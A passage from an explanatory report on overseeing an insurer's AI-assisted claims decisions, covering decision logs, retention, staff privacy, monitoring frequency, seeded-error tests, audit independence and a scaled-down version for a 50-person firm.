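The system should create the entry when the handler makes the decision. A handler who tries in March to explain a decision from November will mostly be guessing. EY's *COSO 2026 and the governance shift in AI-enabled decision-making* goes further and argues that records of AI-assisted judgements must exist within the financial reporting period that relies on them. COSO's guidance doesn't contain this rule, although EY attributes it to COSO. EY sells audit and consulting services, and one of its managing directors co-wrote the guidance.

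American insurers may also need these records for their regulators. Insurance Thought Leadership reports that, under the NAIC's model bulletin, examiners may request the measurements and thresholds an insurer uses to oversee AI, and records of its testing. In March 2026, twelve states were piloting a tool for collecting information about insurers' AI systems.

COSO sets no retention period, so the insurer should choose one based on what it will need the records for. The EU's six-month minimum for high-risk systems may be too short. The insurer could keep each full entry until the claimant can no longer appeal, complain or sue, plus a few months in case a challenge arrives on the last day. It could then delete the personal details and free text and keep the rest to study trends. If a claim is in dispute, the insurer should keep the full entry until the dispute ends.

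A log this detailed also shows how long each handler spends on each claim, so a manager could use it to rank staff. The insurer should state in writing that the log is for managing workloads, training people and finding faults in the AI. As with the seeded tests, managers would see only team figures. One analyst outside the claims department could look for handlers who have stopped opening files, and start by speaking to them privately about their workload. The insurer could make an exception for serious misconduct such as fraud, but require a second person to approve any use of an individual's records.

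Replacing names with codes only partly protects handlers' identities. There are about 23 handlers, so anyone who knows the rota can match the times in the log to a person. Rao and colleagues cite a similar problem with AI agents, whose timestamps and activity details can help an outsider identify the user. The insurer could give managers weekly totals and leave out any group of fewer than five handlers.

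Prompts and AI summaries can include claimants' medical details, and copying these into a log creates another place they could leak from. The log can link to a document in the claims file instead of copying its text, and the insurer can limit who can open the link.

### How often to measure

Rao and colleagues say that how often to monitor AI is an open question, and one workshop participant asked whether "continuous" monitoring really means continuous. For the insurer, how often to monitor a figure depends on how fast it can change and how much data is needed to measure it.

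The insurer should continuously monitor anything that can change within a day: the amount AI pays out, the payment threshold, the model version, and concerns past their deadline. It should check overrides and AI's share of large claims weekly, and the full decision mix and review times monthly.

The catch rate and wrong refusals can wait for the quarterly report, because they depend on samples. If the insurer split its 100 seeded errors into monthly tests and handlers caught 10 of 33 in one month, the interval would run from about 17 to 47 per cent, so the monthly figure would vary widely even if the handlers' work never changed. Once a year, the insurer should time its experienced handlers again, in case a proper review no longer takes 12 minutes.

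Many organisations review their controls on human oversight quarterly or less often, according to PwC. That is too slow when an engineer can change a setting in a minute, so some events should trigger an early check.

| Event | Early check |
|---|---|
| New model version | Run the same old claims through both versions before release; repeat the seeded test after it |
| Changed threshold | Get a second person's approval first; count AI's share the next day; re-decide a sample of the newly automatic payments |
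| Jump in volume | Compare the hours needed with the hours available that week |
| Loss of experienced reviewers | Repeat the seeded test with the remaining team; check who still raises concerns |

COSO wants organisations to reassess the risk of a significant change before it affects operations, including when a vendor makes the change. In one of its case examples, a legal team used AI to find clauses in contracts, and a vendor's update made the system worse at reading documents. The team reversed the update within 24 hours of discovering the problem, but it relied on quarterly monitoring, so a fault like this could go unnoticed for almost three months.

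COSO also warns of "threshold creep", in which gradual changes to a setting lead to too much automation. In its example of a well-controlled system, several people must approve any new threshold, and the results are then sampled to confirm that they are still accurate. Under such a rule, the insurer's engineer could still have lowered the threshold, but more than one person would have known.

A jump in volume can overwhelm reviewers within days. The insurer's handlers have about 615 hours a week. If a storm led to 6,000 claims in one week, proper reviews would take 1,200 hours. The insurer should decide in advance which claims would still get a full review.

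Losing experienced staff can make some figures look better. If the three handlers who raised most of the concerns resigned, the number of concerns would fall sharply and the director would have fewer overdue decisions. Boards may not be looking for this risk. Fewer than half of the boards in NACD's *2026 Public Company Board Practices and Oversight Survey* (2026) had reviewed how AI and related workforce changes would affect their company's talent and capabilities.

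### How reports go wrong

An average catch rate can hide how few errors are caught for the people at greatest risk. Suppose 70 of the insurer's seeded errors were overpayments and 30 were wrongful refusals. If handlers caught 28 of the overpayments but only two of the refusals, the report would still show an overall catch rate of 30 per cent, while the rate for refusals would be 7 per cent, with an interval of about 2 to 21 per cent.

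A steady average may be hiding poor results for one group if, for example, successful appeals over water damage are rising. Before testing, the insurer should decide which groups could suffer most, and then report the worst result among them beside the average. If it chose the groups afterwards, it could pick flattering ones or mistake chance for a pattern.

Figures can also become unreliable when people have a reason to improve them. Participants in the NIST workshops called this problem, known as Goodhart's law, a major challenge. If managers required 12 minutes for every review, some handlers would leave the file open while they did something else. Review times would rise but the catch rate wouldn't, so the insurer should always compare the two. It should also compare the number of appeals with the results of blind re-review, because a company can reduce appeals by making them harder to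 file.

COSO recommends linking performance objectives to AI outcomes where relevant, including accuracy and how well users follow controls. Someone whose bonus depended on such a figure could be tempted to game it. It would be safer to judge the director of claims operations on whether she fixed the faults found in testing, and to have someone outside her department run the retest.

A team may produce the figures that others use to judge it. PwC found that the technology function is accountable for AI-supported decisions in 63 per cent of organisations, and warns that the person overseeing the technology is often also responsible for ensuring its results are correct. One participant in the NIST workshops asked how anyone could trust internal compliance monitoring when compliance failures are so common. Leaders should be suspicious if results are always just inside the limit, if definitions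 change after a bad quarter, or if nobody else can reproduce the figures.

At the insurer, somebody outside the claims department should choose the samples and calculate the results. Internal audit can then check the whole process. An auditor could recompute every figure on the page from the raw logs, ask an independent handler to decide 50 claims again (about 10 hours' work), and pick a few breaches and check whether the agreed action happened. If AI helped write the report, perhaps by summarising handlers' reasons for overrides, the auditor should read a sample of the original reasons herself.

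Auditors may lack the skills or staff for this. Radical Compliance's *Internal Audit in Tumultuous Times* reports a survey in which only 28 per cent of internal auditors were confident that they could audit AI risks effectively. This appears to be the survey of 213 audit leaders that Auto Remarketing attributes to AuditBoard, which sells audit software and may profit from these doubts. Journal of Accountancy's *Audit report card* reports a separate survey of 373 heads of internal audit, mostly in the United States, in which 18 per cent said they had lost staff in 2025, up from 11 per cent in 2024. If the insurer's auditors can't do the work, the board can hire outside evaluators.

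A stale register is easier to detect. The insurer handles 100,000 claims a quarter, so if the entries for payment decisions add up to only 97,000, about 3,000 claims are following a route that nobody has listed. Another sign is a long list of entries all marked as checked on the same afternoon. The best safeguard is to make updating the register part of each change, so that an engineer can't raise the payment limit until the register's owner has amended the entry.

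Reports can also become outdated without anyone noticing. In an example from COSO, a marketing team's AI kept summarising competitors' activity after one data source had stopped updating, so the summaries missed a major competitor's new product. Each line of the insurer's report should therefore show the date of its newest data.

If a figure has been past its limit for two quarters and the board's minutes record no decision, the dashboard isn't working, even if it is accurate. The insurer should keep a remediation log, which COSO recommends, recording each problem, its cause, the correction and the result of a retest. The board could still accept a breach, but only in writing and until a fixed date.

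Fewer than half of directors regularly receive real-time or near-real-time performance data between meetings, according to Corporate Board Member's *New Research*. The insurer's directors don't need a live view of the claims queue, but somebody should phone the chair as soon as a serious figure passes its limit.

### An organisation of 50 people

KPMG's *COSO releases GenAI roadmap* (2026) notes that COSO's guidance applies to all entities, and COSO wants governance to suit an organisation's size, complexity and use of AI. COSO gives small organisations little detail beyond this, so they have to adapt the guidance themselves.

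A firm with 50 employees might make 300 AI-influenced decisions a quarter, such as shortlisting job applicants and refusing refunds. Its register can be a spreadsheet of 10 to 20 rows, which an office manager could compile in a few days by talking to everyone. Staff can take concerns to the managing director, who can switch the AI off, or to a named deputy. Before buying a tool, the firm should ask whether it can download the AI's outputs and whether the vendor announces new versions, because a small customer may struggle to negotiate these terms later.

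A firm that makes few AI-influenced decisions needs a different test from random sampling. If AI is wrong in 5 per cent of 300 decisions, a random sample of 30 will contain only one or two errors on average. The firm would learn more from a blind re-review of every refusal. At 10 minutes each, 30 refusals a quarter would take five hours.

The firm can also plant 20 errors a quarter. If reviewers caught six of them, the interval for the catch rate would run from about 15 to 52 per cent. That range is narrow enough to reveal a serious problem but too wide to track improvement, so the firm should combine the results over a year.

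Averaging the results of a team of two reviewers doesn't keep either person's results private, so the managing director should promise not to use test results for discipline or pay. The firm probably has no internal auditor, but people from different departments can check each other's cases, and an outside accountant could recalculate the figures once a year.

The quarterly report needs only four lines: how many decisions AI makes alone, how many planted errors reviewers caught, how many refusals were wrong, and the age of the oldest open concern. If the firm has time for only one test, it should decide its refused cases again, because this finds people it wrongly refused while it may still be able to correct the mistake.
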